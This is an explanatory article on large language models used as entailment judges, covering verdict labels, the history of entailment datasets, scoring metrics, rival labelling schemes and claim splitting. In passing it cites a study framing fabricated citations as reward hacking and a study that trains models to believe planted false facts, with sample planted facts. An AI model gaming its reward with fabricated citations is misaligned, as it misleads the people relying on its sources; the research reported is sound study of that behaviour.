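# Using language models to judge whether a text supports a claim: prompts, reliability and the inconclusive label

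## What an entailment judge is given and what it returns

An entailment judge is a large language model that checks whether a text supports a claim. It receives the claim, usually one sentence, and a reference, which is the only evidence it may use. It returns the verdict *true* if the reference supports the claim, *false* if the reference contradicts it, and *inconclusive* if the reference does neither. Researchers and companies run such judges over thousands of citations, summaries and chatbot answers and publish the share that passed, so a judge's errors affect the published figures.

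A judge might be given this reference about an invented medical trial: "The trial enrolled 412 adults at nine hospitals. Relapse fell in the treated group. Nobody died." Here are four claims it might have to check against the reference.

| Claim | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More than 400 adults took part | True | 412 adults enrolled |
| Two patients died | False | Nobody died |
| The trial was run in Germany | Inconclusive | The reference names no country |
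| Treatment cut relapse by a third | Inconclusive, under the usual rule | The reference gives the fall but not its size |

The relapse claim is harder to label because the reference supports only half of it. In *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues (2007) told annotators to answer yes only if the text supports the whole claim, which rules out a yes here. Nothing in the reference excludes a fall of a third, so the answer isn't no either, which leaves inconclusive. The rule can be hard to apply. The organisers discarded 19.2% of their pairs because annotators disagreed, generally where the claim was more specific than the text. Some later schemes add a label for such cases. In *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) let annotators mark evidence as partial support, as when the claim is that Elon Musk is the founder,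 CEO and chief engineer of SpaceX and the evidence mentions only the job of CEO.

### Textual entailment

The verdict *true* means that the text entails the claim. Under the definition of textual entailment that Giampiccolo and colleagues used, a text entails a claim if a person with ordinary knowledge of language and the world can infer from the text that the claim is most likely true. Logicians use a stricter definition, which requires the claim to be true in every possible circumstance where the text is true.

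Most readers would accept the claim that more than 400 adults took part, but it does not strictly follow from the text. Twenty of the 412 could have withdrawn before the first dose, leaving 392 who actually took part. PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop* (2005) contain a similar case, in which the text describes a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the claim is that he died in 1993. The organisers conceded that he could in theory have been wounded in May 1993 and died of his injuries in 1994, but they kept the label "true".

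Strict entailment also counts too many claims as supported. Korman, Mack and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Textual Entailment*, point out that a self-contradictory text strictly implies every claim, and that a list of axioms strictly implies theorems whose proofs no ordinary reader could find. Yet it misses some inferences that readers rightly draw. Readers infer from "Most of the passengers survived" that some died, although the sentence would still be true if everyone had lived.

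Korman and colleagues then amend the reader's test to ask what a reader would be *justified* in inferring. In one of their cases, a man is enjoying a relaxing bath. The text supports the claim that he has no morbid fear of bathing, though hardly any reader would think of it. In another, a man enters a raffle with a million tickets. He most probably lost, but the text leaves open who won. The raffle is the more useful case for anyone building a judge because it shows that a claim can be likely without being supported. If most trials of this kind took place in Germany, the claim about Germany would probably be true, but the right verdict would still be inconclusive.

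Every judge needs some background knowledge. "There are Algerians in Paris" supports "there are Algerians in France" only for a reader who knows that Paris is in France. Korman and colleagues conclude that entailment is relative to a group of readers. For example, a chemist can infer the formula from the name "ferrous sulfate heptahydrate", but most people can't. The instruction to use only the reference therefore always has an unwritten exception for common knowledge, and people disagree about what counts as common knowledge.

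Support runs in one direction. The statement that 412 adults enrolled supports the claim that more than 400 took part, but not the reverse. A similarity score, such as one computed by turning each text into a vector with a sentence encoder and comparing the two, can't capture this difference because it is the same in either order.

Support also differs from truth. Korman and colleagues note that one may infer "the moon is made of cheese" from "the moon is made of green cheese" without believing either. If the trial's investigators overlooked two deaths, the claim that two patients died is true, but the correct verdict is still *false*, because the verdict describes how the claim relates to the reference. Likewise, the trial may well have taken place in Germany, whatever the verdict on that claim. To infer from a verdict that a claim is actually true or false, one must also assume that the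 reference is right.

### From the entailment challenges to prompted models

The task dates from a series of contests that began under PASCAL, a European research network. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini, who organised the first contest, argued that question answering, summarisation and several other applications needed the same skill, and that researchers should measure it on its own. The contest's data paired a sentence or two of text with a shorter hypothesis, and half the pairs were labelled true and half false. Seventeen groups submitted systems, and the best scored below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. Two years later the best system reached 80%.

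With only yes and no to choose from, a judge has to answer no both to a claim the reference contradicts, such as "two patients died", and to one it doesn't address, such as "the trial was run in Germany". *Contradictions and Justifications* (Voorhees, 2008) reports on a pilot at the third challenge that split the no into contradiction and unknown. Eight organisations submitted twelve sets of answers for the same 800 pairs. The systems returned "contradiction" for roughly one pair in ten, about as often as the answer key did, but they caught only 101 of a possible 864 contradictions (12%) across the twelve sets. When a system returned "contradiction", the text more often supported the claim than contradicted it. The fourth challenge still adopted the three-way decision.

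*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) introduced a much larger dataset, the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, built from photo captions. Workers saw a caption and wrote one new caption that was definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one that was definitely false. The corpus contains 570,152 pairs, labelled *entailment*, *neutral* or *contradiction*.

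The photos also let workers assume that both sentences described the same scene, which matters for the label *contradiction*. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both sentences are about the same boat. (Similarly, "Two patients died" is false in the example above on the assumption that the claim is about this trial.) Annotators still agreed least on the middle label, *neutral*. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.77 on contradiction, 0.72 on entailment and 0.60 on neutral.

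The tasks described so far supplied the text with the claim, but *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) required systems to find the text. Annotators wrote 185,445 claims by extracting and altering facts from Wikipedia. Other annotators labelled each claim *supported*, *refuted* or *not enough info*, and selected the sentences that justified each *supported* or *refuted* label. The guidelines were cautious. Given a sentence that calls Shakira a Colombian singer, annotators were to label "Shakira is Canadian" *not enough info*, since people can hold two citizenships. *Not enough info* means that nothing in Wikipedia settles the claim, whereas *neutral* means only that a single caption doesn't, so the two labels match only loosely. Some later users of the dataset merged *refuted* with *not enough info*. For example, *TRUE* (2022), a collection of tests for factual consistency, counts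 FEVER's supported claims as consistent and all the rest as inconsistent.

Small trained models, known as NLI classifiers, soon did well on data of this kind. *How Many Examples, and Which Ones?* (2026) reports scores on MultiNLI, a successor to the Stanford corpus with more varied text, of 86.7% for the larger version of BERT in 2018 and 91.1% for the larger DeBERTa. At first, prompted general-purpose models did much worse than these classifiers. *ChatGPT as a Factual Inconsistency Evaluator for Text Summarization* (2023) describes an early version of today's judge, which asked ChatGPT only for a yes or no on whether a summary was consistent with its source document.

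By late 2024, the gold labels, which researchers treat as correct, had become part of the difficulty. Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in Inference*, tested six models that had not been trained to follow instructions. All did poorly on most of the datasets without worked examples in the prompt and much better with even one. Madaan and colleagues then read 40 MultiNLI items that the largest model, Llama 3.1 405B, had answered differently from the gold label, and found every one open to interpretation. On one of them, 31 of 100 human annotators had chosen the model's answer.

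Entailment judges are now often used to check sources. Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, compared eight judges on whether cited web pages support the sentences that cite them. They also considered training, where a judge's verdicts can serve as the reward and the trained model picks up the judge's biases. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), a judge checks sentences from clinical answers against verbatim quotes from medical guidelines. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) instead has a model list every detail of a summary that contradicts the source text or cannot be verified from it.

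### How to score a judge

The simplest score is accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the gold label. It can mislead badly when one label is rare. In a hypothetical set of 100 claims, people labelled 60 true, 30 false and 10 inconclusive. Judge A never returns inconclusive, while Judge B returns it too readily. Each cell below gives the number of true, false and inconclusive verdicts, in that order.

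| Gold label | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| True (60 claims) | 58 / 2 / 0 | 51 / 1 / 8 |
| False (30 claims) | 2 / 28 / 0 | 1 / 25 / 4 |
| Inconclusive (10 claims) | 6 / 4 / 0 | 1 / 1 / 8 |

Judge A gets 86 claims right and Judge B gets 84, so someone choosing on accuracy alone would pick Judge A, even though it leaves out a third of the task.

The problem is visible in accuracy per label, or recall, which is the share of claims with a given gold label that the judge gets right. Judge A scores 97% on true, 93% on false and 0% on inconclusive, while Judge B scores 85%, 83% and 80%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of a judge's three scores, so each label counts equally, however common it is.

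Recall has a blind spot of its own, since a judge that returned inconclusive for everything would score 100% on that label. F1 guards against this by combining recall with precision, the share of the judge's verdicts of a given kind that are correct. For one label,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP counts the claims that rightly received the label, FP those that wrongly received it and FN those that should have received it and did not. For Judge B on inconclusive this gives 16 / (16 + 12 + 2), or 0.53, because 12 of its 20 inconclusive verdicts were wrong. Macro F1 is the unweighted mean of F1 over the labels.

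Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed agreement, which is the same as accuracy, and p_e is the agreement expected if the judge and the annotators each kept their own label frequencies but assigned labels at random. Judge A returned true 66 times and false 34 times, so p_e is 0.60 × 0.66 + 0.30 × 0.34, or about 0.50, and kappa is 0.72. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two annotators, and the Stanford and FEVER teams both used it to measure agreement among human annotators.

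| Measure | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86% | 84% |
| Balanced accuracy | 63% | 83% |
| Macro F1 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Kappa corrects for chance but weights every claim equally, so ten inconclusive claims in a hundred are too few to change it much. Judge A's defect could go unnoticed in a paper that reports only accuracy and kappa.

Real test sets are unbalanced in this way. In Voorhees's data only 72 of the 800 pairs were contradictions, so a system that never returned "contradiction" could have scored 91% by getting every other pair right. One of the twelve entries never returned it, but that entry also did poorly on the other pairs and scored 45%. For all twelve entries together, accuracy works out at 51% and balanced accuracy at 41%.

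A judge's accuracy also depends on the mix of labels in the data. In FEVER's training data 55% of the claims are supported, but Thorne and colleagues split the test set equally among the three labels. A judge that got every supported and refuted claim right but never returned *not enough info* would score 75% on the training mix and 67% on the test mix. The effect can be larger with two labels. Only 18.4% of the citations in the benchmark by Leung and colleagues support their claims, so a judge that rejected everything would reach 81.6% accuracy with a kappa of zero.

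Some checkers return a score instead of a label. Researchers often evaluate these with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen supported claim scores higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one, which is 0.5 for random scoring. In *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026), the AUROC of a judge built on Claude Opus 4.8 ranged from 0.73 to 0.92 across four sources of data, so a judge's result on one dataset does not reliably predict its result on another.

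None of these measures shows the direction of the errors, so Leung and colleagues report the false positive rate (the share of bad citations that the judge accepts), the false negative rate (the share of good ones that it rejects) and the drift (the judge's pass rate minus the gold pass rate). They found that judges with similar F1 differed substantially on all three. The invented judges also differ on all three. People labelled 60 of the 100 claims true, while Judge A would label 66 true and Judge B 53.

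## What the labels true, false and inconclusive mean

Whoever designs a judge decides how much support counts as *true* and how much contradiction counts as *false*, and *inconclusive* takes whatever remains. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, write this as a definition with two thresholds. Their definition concerns a language model's own knowledge, meaning whatever the model retained from training, because they wanted to find out which statements a model treats as true. It suits a judge once the reference R takes the place of that knowledge. A claim c is

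- true if P(c | R) ≥ t,
- false if P(not c | R) ≥ f,
- inconclusive if P(c | R) < t and P(not c | R) < f.

P(c | R) is the probability of the claim given the reference, and t and f are thresholds that the designer picks. Suppose both are 0.9. A claim with probability 0.95 is labeled true, one with probability 0.05 is labeled false because its negation has probability 0.95, and one with probability 0.6 is labeled inconclusive. A designer who thinks it worse to call a sound claim false than to miss an error can raise f without raising t, as the FEVER guidelines in effect did in the Shakira example.

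The definition works better if P measures how strongly the reference itself supports a statement than if P is an ordinary probability. With ordinary probability, "he lost" in the raffle example from the previous section would wrongly pass almost any threshold. The ordinary probabilities of a claim and its negation must add up to 1, but degrees of support need not. For example, a reference that never mentions a country gives almost no support to "the trial was run in Germany" or to its negation. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also reject the assumption that the values for a claim and its negation must add up to 1. They test models on sentences about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", where a model should have no support for the sentence or its negation.

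Under this reading, a claim can count as both true and false, because a reference that contradicts itself can strongly support both the claim and its negation. Any scheme that might be used on such references needs another rule for this case.

### Five situations behind one label

An inconclusive verdict means only that the claim reached neither threshold. At least five situations can produce it, and they need different remedies.

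| Situation | Example from the invented trial | What might settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The reference is silent | "The trial was run in Germany" | Another source |
| The reference covers part of the claim | "Treatment cut relapse by a third" | Another source, or splitting the claim |
| The reference contradicts itself | "Nobody died", if a later table lists a death | Finding out which passage is right |
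| The claim is ambiguous | "The trial treated 412 adults", which may or may not include the control group | Rewording the claim |
| The judge is unsure | The verdict changes from one call to the next | A better judge, or a person |

Published schemes handle all five differently, and some of them send a case to *true* or *false* that others would leave open.

### When the reference is silent

Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, had three language models write about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles from memory, then checked claims from samples of them against Wikipedia and selected websites. Their prompt says that absence of evidence is never refutation, and it allows the judge to return *refuted* only if the evidence contains a statement incompatible with the claim. For example, evidence that a school was founded in 1850 refutes the claim that it was founded in 1920, but evidence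 that the school is in Paris and offers art programmes leaves the claim *insufficient*, their label for inconclusive.

Without this rule, they argue, a judge treats a text that doesn't mention a claim as contradicting it, and so overstates the rate of false claims. The judge sometimes made this mistake even with the rule. A program searched the explanations given with *refuted* verdicts for phrases such as "does not mention", and changed 2.3% of those verdicts to *insufficient*. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) applies a similar rule to web searches. Its judge looks up a citation and has a separate label, *unverifiable*. It may call the citation fabricated only on positive evidence, such as evidence that the work does not exist.

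*Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) takes the opposite approach. Its judge returns *refute* when the evidence contradicts the claim or when a thorough search finds nothing to support it.

Each rule makes sense for some references. Silence counts against a claim to the extent that the reference would have mentioned the matter if the claim were true. The full report of a medical trial would almost certainly mention two deaths, so its silence would be a reason to doubt them. A three-sentence summary might well leave out the country, so its silence on Germany means very little. If scientists agreed on something, a good search of the literature should find some sign of it. But the second rule depends on the search being thorough, because a claim is also labelled false when the search engine misses the evidence for it.

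Claims about the reference itself are an exception to the *LLMpedia* rule. Luo, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Generated Investment Research Memos Need Validation*, had four AI agents write 1,440 investment memos from company filings and checked 77,272 claims against the same filings. One memo on Home Depot stated that comparable sales growth was "not disclosed", although the earnings release gave it as 0.8%. A "not disclosed" claim is supported if the reference doesn't contain the information and refuted if it does. A judge that followed the *LLMpedia* rule strictly would label every correct "not disclosed" claim *insufficient*.

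### When the reference supports part of the claim

The 2024 retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) track at TREC, a long-running series of information retrieval contests, tested systems that answer questions from retrieved passages and cite them. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes how people and GPT-4o used three levels to judge whether the cited passages support the answers. *Full support* means that the passage supports everything in the answer sentence, *partial support* that it supports only part of it, and *no support* that it supports none of it. The levels score 1, 0.5 and 0.

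The weight of 0.5 for partial support is a convention, and the average score depends heavily on it. The human judges, working from scratch, labelled 6,742 pairs of sentence and passage, 2,752 as full support and 1,652 as partial support. The average over all pairs is 53% with the track's weights. It would be 41% if partial support counted for nothing and 65% if it counted in full.

The gap between counting partial support and requiring full support can be far wider. In *Verifiable by Construction*, the study of quotes in clinical answers, the quotes supported at least part of the claim for 97.7% of Claude Opus 5's claims, but the whole claim for only 37.1%. The choice also affects comparisons between models. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro score almost the same when partial support counts, at 97.3% and 97.4%, but 33.1% and 72.0% when only full support does.

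The judge in that study also records why a quote doesn't fully support a claim. The claim may add a point that isn't in the quote, or overstate one that is. For example, "treatment cut relapse by a third" adds a figure to the trial summary, while "treatment ended relapse" overstates the fall in relapse. A longer quote may fix the first problem by supplying the missing figure, but an overstated claim has to be toned down.

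*LLMpedia* has no label for partial support, and its prompt assigns *insufficient* to claims that the evidence addresses "only partially". Similar label names can also have different meanings. In *RefVerifier* (2026), a tool that checks references in scientific manuscripts, *not supported* means that the evidence refutes the claim. In the TREC guidelines, *no support* means that the passage is completely irrelevant. Someone comparing "unsupported" rates from the two could therefore be comparing how often evidence refutes a claim with how often a cited passage is irrelevant.

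### When the evidence conflicts

Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked language models to state everything they could about a subject, then had a judge compare each statement with passages from Wikipedia and the web. If the passages both support and contradict a statement, the judge must answer *neutral* "rather than picking a side". The two-threshold definition doesn't cover claims that pass both tests, and this rule gives them the same label as claims that pass neither.

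With only three labels, a reader can't tell a disputed claim from one that nobody has written about. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a dataset of 4,568 real-world claims with evidence from the web, adds a fourth label, *conflicting evidence/cherry-picking*, because sources can legitimately disagree. In *The Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task* (2024), a contest built on the dataset, annotators were to choose this label if a claim had both supporting and refuting evidence.

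Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, gives a practical reason for distinguishing missing evidence from conflicting evidence. More searching may supply what is missing, but it can't resolve a conflict in the evidence already found. For example, the evidence on the claim "face masks cause hypoxia" contradicts it for healthy people but includes a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for a long time. A system that searches again after every inconclusive verdict would keep collecting evidence of both kinds.

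A third label meant for missing evidence does not catch these cases by itself. When Xu offered a judge only *supports*, *refutes* and *not enough evidence*, it picked a side on more than 84% of the claims that the dataset labels as conflicting. So a three-label prompt needs an explicit instruction like the one in *Beyond Questions*. (The 84% depends on the dataset's labels being right, and nobody has published how well annotators agree on the conflicting label in particular.)

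Some conflicts are only apparent. Xu built a second test set by joining Wikipedia passages from before and after an edit, and points out that the later passage may just update the earlier one. Similarly, an interim report with no deaths and a final report with one would appear to conflict over the claim "nobody died". Adding a date to the claim would resolve the conflict.

Other systems resolve conflicts between documents without an explicit rule for them. *MiniCheck* (2024), a small model trained to check claims, compares a claim with each document separately and counts it as supported if any document supports it. A claim that one document supports and another contradicts therefore counts as supported.

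### When the claim is ambiguous or the judge is unsure

Tests of what a model believes often have to score vague text, because they label free-form answers rather than specific claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) trained models to treat a false statement in the prompt as something they know. A judge then reads the model's answer to a question along with two descriptions, one of a world where the false statement is true and one of the real world. The judge decides which world the answer fits or returns *ambiguous*.

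The definition of *ambiguous*, which comes from earlier work by Slocum and colleagues, covers answers that are vague, that could fit either world, that mix the two, that contradict key facts of either, or that contain invented details matching neither. For example, one planted fact is that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas, and one question asks how high Canada's capital sits. An answer could be labelled *ambiguous* because it is vague ("Quite high, I think"), because it mixes the two worlds ("New York City, about ten metres above the sea"), or because it fits neither ("Toronto, at about 80 metres").

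This does little harm for the researchers' purpose, because they report the share of all answers that act on the planted fact, and an ambiguous answer doesn't count towards that share. But the same label wouldn't help much in finding out whether a model that fails the test is evasive, confused or mistaken.

Most schemes don't separate the judge's doubt about which label to choose from doubt in the text itself. The TREC prompt tells an unsure judge to use its "best judgment" in choosing one of the three levels, so the label doesn't show that the judge was unsure. In *Verifiable by Construction*, a judge that cannot decide must choose the label that gives the claim less credit. This makes the scores stricter when the judge is weak, so a model under test can lose points because of the judge's limitations rather than its own errors.

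Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad train a probe, a classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, to sort statements into *true*, *false* and *neither*. They note that a score of 0.5 from an ordinary probe could mean either that the model doesn't represent the statement as true or false, or that the probe can't detect how the model represents it. To distinguish these cases, their probe uses conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of labels with a guaranteed probability, such as 90%, of containing the right one. A set containing only *neither* indicates that the model doesn't represent the statement as true or false, while a set containing *true* and *neither* means that the probe can't determine which of those labels applies.

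A simpler way to record a prompted judge's uncertainty is to have it give a confidence score with each verdict. The *LLMpedia* prompt uses a score between 0 and 1, which distinguishes a high-confidence *insufficient* from a low-confidence one. There is no guarantee that these scores are reliable unless someone has checked them against gold labels.

### Which label takes precedence

The parts of a claim can have different labels. "The trial enrolled 412 adults, and two of them died" can be right about enrolment and wrong about deaths. *Verifiable by Construction* labels the whole claim *contradicted* if the quote contradicts any part of it, even if the quote supports the rest. This matches how "and" works in logic, where the combined statement is true if every part is true, false if any part is false, and inconclusive if some part is open but none is false.

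If the rule is applied strictly, one trivial error is enough to make a long sentence false. Luo and colleagues therefore require that the evidence contradict a *material* part of the claim, which leaves the judge to decide what is material. Xu's prompt instead tells the judge to label a claim *conflicting* when it has a true core but a misleading framing, and not to reduce a conflicting case to *refutes* even when the misleading part dominates. A half-true claim can therefore be labelled *contradicted* under one scheme and *conflicting* under the other without either judge making a mistake.

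The *LLMpedia* and TREC schemes differ in the same way. The table applies both schemes to the four claims about the invented trial and to the two-part claim above.

| Claim | *LLMpedia* label | TREC label and weight |
|---|---|---|
| More than 400 adults took part | Supported | Full support, 1 |
| Two patients died | Refuted | No support, 0 |
| The trial was run in Germany | Insufficient | No support, 0 |
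| Treatment cut relapse by a third | Insufficient | Partial support, 0.5 |
| The trial enrolled 412 adults, and two of them died | Refuted | Partial support, 0.5 |

The TREC scheme has no label for contradiction, so the claims about deaths and Germany both score 0. It also gives a false claim a higher score when a correct detail is added. "Two patients died" scores 0, but would score 0.5 if it included a correct enrolment figure. The *LLMpedia* scheme avoids this but gives the same label to the relapse claim, which is half right, and the claim about Germany, for which the summary has no evidence. Splitting the relapse claim in two before judging would remove most of the disagreement over it, since each half would then have a clear label under either scheme.

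### Merging false with inconclusive

Many checkers have only two labels. *MiniCheck* returns *supported* or *unsupported* and has no separate label for contradiction because contradictions are rare in its benchmark. Part of its training data comes from ANLI, a dataset with the usual three labels. *MiniCheck* relabels both *contradiction* and *neutral* in that data as *unsupported*.

Besides rarity, disagreement over the finer labels is a reason to merge them. *GANDR* (2026), a system that audits claims in legal answers, uses four labels. Its verdicts matched those of two law-trained annotators on only 45.8% of items, with a kappa of 0.275. Often the tool and the annotators agreed that a claim lacked support and differed only over which of the remaining labels to apply. Merging those labels would remove such disagreements, and some uses don't need the distinction. For example, a lawyer checking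 whether a cited case backs a sentence will strike the citation whichever of those labels applies.

Merging "refuted" and "insufficient" into one label does matter when measuring how often a model is wrong. In articles that GPT-5 mini wrote on subjects Wikipedia covers, Saeed and Razniewski found 68.4% of claims supported, 1.2% refuted and 30.5% insufficient. With two labels, about 32% would have been labelled unsupported, and a reader might well have taken that as the model's error rate.

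With only two labels, the trend would also have been misleading, because it would have shown only the decline in support. The model wrote its first article about the engineer Vannevar Bush and then followed links to more obscure subjects. The evidence supported 94.0% of claims one link away and 56.0% six links away. The share of claims with insufficient evidence rose from 4% to 43%, while the refuted share never rose above 2%.

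Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model's claims about obscure subjects are not false more often than its other claims, and that the evidence doesn't cover the model's knowledge of those subjects. Their figures don't establish this. Nobody could check the claims labelled insufficient, and a model may well be wrong more often about facts that few people have written down. Keeping the third label shows what share of the claims went unchecked, but not how many of those are true.

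The error rate of the investment memos depends on which labels count as errors. The filings refuted 1.28% of the claims in memos by Claude Sonnet 4.6. A further 10.57% were unverified, meaning that the filings could not settle them, and 42.48% were only partially verified. The error rate is 1.3% if only refuted claims count, 12% if unverified claims also count, and 54% if partially verified claims count too. Luo and colleagues count only refuted claims. They concede that this can understate the risk, because a claim about events after the reporting period may be labelled unverified when no sentence in the filings contradicts it.

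Their main result also depends on a separate label for contradiction. They call a memo contaminated if it contains at least one refuted claim, and 40.6% of Claude's memos were contaminated. A single label for refuted and unverified claims would apply to about 12% of claims. A memo has about 50 claims, so if they were independent, the chance that at least one had this label would be 1 − 0.88⁵⁰, or over 99%. Nearly every memo would then count as contaminated, and the measure would no longer help a reader decide which ones to check first.

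The percentage of claims judged true depends on whether the total includes the inconclusive ones. If a judge labels 100 claims and finds 60 true, 10 false and 30 inconclusive, the true claims make up 60% of all claims, but about 86% of the 70 labelled either true or false.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Support over all claims | 60 / 100 | 60% |
| Support over decided verdicts | 60 / 70 | 86% |
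| Error rate, false only | 10 / 100 | 10% |
| Error rate, false and inconclusive | 40 / 100 | 40% |

Papers calculate the support rate either with or without inconclusive claims, sometimes under the same name. In *LLMpedia*, "precision" leaves out the insufficient claims, so GPT-5 mini has a precision of 97.1% although only 68.4% of its claims are supported. In *Beyond Questions*, "precision" is the share of all statements that the passages support, so every neutral verdict lowers it. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore, a common measure of factuality in long answers, which also divides by all claims.

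The choice can reverse the ranking of two models. A second model with 75 true, 20 false and 5 inconclusive verdicts would beat the first on support over all claims (75% to 60%) and would have a lower error rate if inconclusive counts as an error (25% to 40%). But it would have less support over decided verdicts (79% to 86%) and make twice as many false claims. Readers can calculate all of these rates if a paper publishes the three counts, but they can't recover the counts from a single percentage.

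## Preparing the claim and choosing the reference text

A judge that receives a whole paragraph as its claim can return only one verdict for it. Most systems therefore start by splitting the answer into atomic claims, adding the context each one needs to make sense alone, and discarding uncheckable statements. They also choose the reference text, which may be a whole document or a few passages found by a search. A mistake in this preparation can change the verdict even if the judge makes no error.

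### Splitting an answer into atomic claims

The usual procedure comes from FActScore, a 2023 method that breaks model-written biographies into single facts and checks each one against Wikipedia. SAFE, from 2024, extended FActScore's splitting prompt and added a second prompt that rewrites each fact to stand alone. It then checked the rewritten facts with Google Search.

Splitting separates the two halves of "Treatment cut relapse by a third", the claim about the invented trial that was inconclusive as a whole.

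| Claim after splitting | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Treatment cut relapse | True |
| The fall in relapse was a third | Inconclusive |

Splitting the claim shows the reader which half lacks support. It also raises the support rate from zero to one half, so rates for atomic claims are not comparable with rates for whole sentences.

Splitting can also stop a judge from being too lenient with long claims. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how strong evidence for two parts of a claim can outweigh a contradiction of the third, so that the whole claim passes. The error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) similarly found that the system had failed to split some multi-part statements, which then passed on partial evidence.

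This protection depends on how the system combines the verdicts. "The trial enrolled 412 adults at nine hospitals, and two of them died" has two true parts and one false one, so a majority vote would label it true, but the strict rule for "and", which requires every part to be true, would label it false. *CREDENCE* describes its method once as a majority vote and once as the strict rule.

Splitting an answer into separate claims can make a harmless statement false if the split drops a qualifier. Suppose an answer contains the sentence "Nobody died, although two patients had died in an earlier trial." A careless split produces "Nobody died" and "Two patients died", and the judge correctly labels the second claim false, even though the answer placed those deaths in an earlier trial. With "in an earlier trial" restored, the verdict would be inconclusive.

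Extracted claims fairly often lose a qualification that was in the original text. In *VeriFact*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four annotators examine 451 claims that SAFE extracted from chatbot answers. The annotators found 12.7% incomplete, and about half of those had lost a condition. For example, one claim was that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more, without the condition that demand for gold jewellery disappears.

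Splitting can also lose the connection between two facts. "The trial used nine hospitals, which is why nobody died" might become one claim about the hospitals and one about the deaths. Both claims are true, but the reference doesn't support the explanation linking them. Liu and colleagues found an average of 1.24 such omissions and 24.5 extracted claims per answer.

Their system, VeriFact, adds a repair step. Three language models look for incomplete claims and missing connections, and a further prompt rewrites or adds claims where any of the three finds a problem. Individual models agreed poorly with the annotators (an average kappa of 0.33), but together they found 89% of the incomplete claims and 85% of the missing connections. Many of the problems they flagged were not real, which Liu and colleagues accept because rewriting should leave an already complete claim intact. VeriFact produced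 19.2% fewer incomplete claims than the best method they compared it with.

A splitter can also invent a connection. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) used another system called *VeriFact* to check summaries of hospital stays against patients' records. One summary listed several tests, including a chest X-ray and a heart ultrasound, followed by several conditions that the tests had not found. The summary made sense, but the splitter extracted a claim that paired the heart ultrasound with orbital cellulitis, an infection around the eye that such a scan can't detect.

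### How often extracted claims follow from their source

Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, compared their claim extraction method, Claimify, with SAFE, VeriScore and DnD on 396 answers from Microsoft's chatbot. DnD splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt.

They used an entailment judge built on GPT-4o to check whether each claim followed from its source sentence, read together with the surrounding text and the user's question. They also broke the sentences into details and measured how many of the checkable details each method kept and how many of the uncheckable ones it left out.

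| Method | Claims tested | Claims that follow from the source | Checkable details kept | Uncheckable details left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore has the highest share of extracted claims that follow from the source, but it misses nearly half of what could be checked. A method can achieve a high share by extracting only the easy claims, so evaluations also need to measure how much checkable content it misses.

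The judge's labels conflicted with the researchers' on 5 of 80 claims. That error rate of about 6% makes the 2.4-point gap between Claimify and SAFE less reliable than DnD's gap of about ten points. An off-the-shelf NLI classifier's labels conflicted with the researchers' on 32 or 12 of the 80 claims, depending on how they set it up.

Badly split claims may matter less for an average score than for a single verdict. *VetScore* (2026), which checks answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual review of 120 text segments and the claims split from them. Eleven segments had problems, mostly minor. Correcting them changed the scores of those segments by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged over all 120.

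### Filling in missing context

A sentence such as "It enrolled 412 adults" is unclear outside its paragraph, so the system has to replace "it" with "the trial". Other missing context is harder to notice. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast on electric vehicles in which John Smith supports government regulations. The extracted claim "John Smith supports government regulations" leaves out electric vehicles, so a search might find him opposing regulation of AI or healthcare, and the judge would then call the claim false.

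Because people can't reliably spot such gaps by reading the claim, Metropolitansky and Larson test whether the missing context changes the verdict. A model writes the fullest version of the claim that the original text allows. The system searches for evidence separately for the short and full versions, and a judge checks each against its own evidence. With Google Search, the two verdicts differed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims, the lowest rate, and 13.0% of DnD's, the highest, with SAFE and VeriScore in between.

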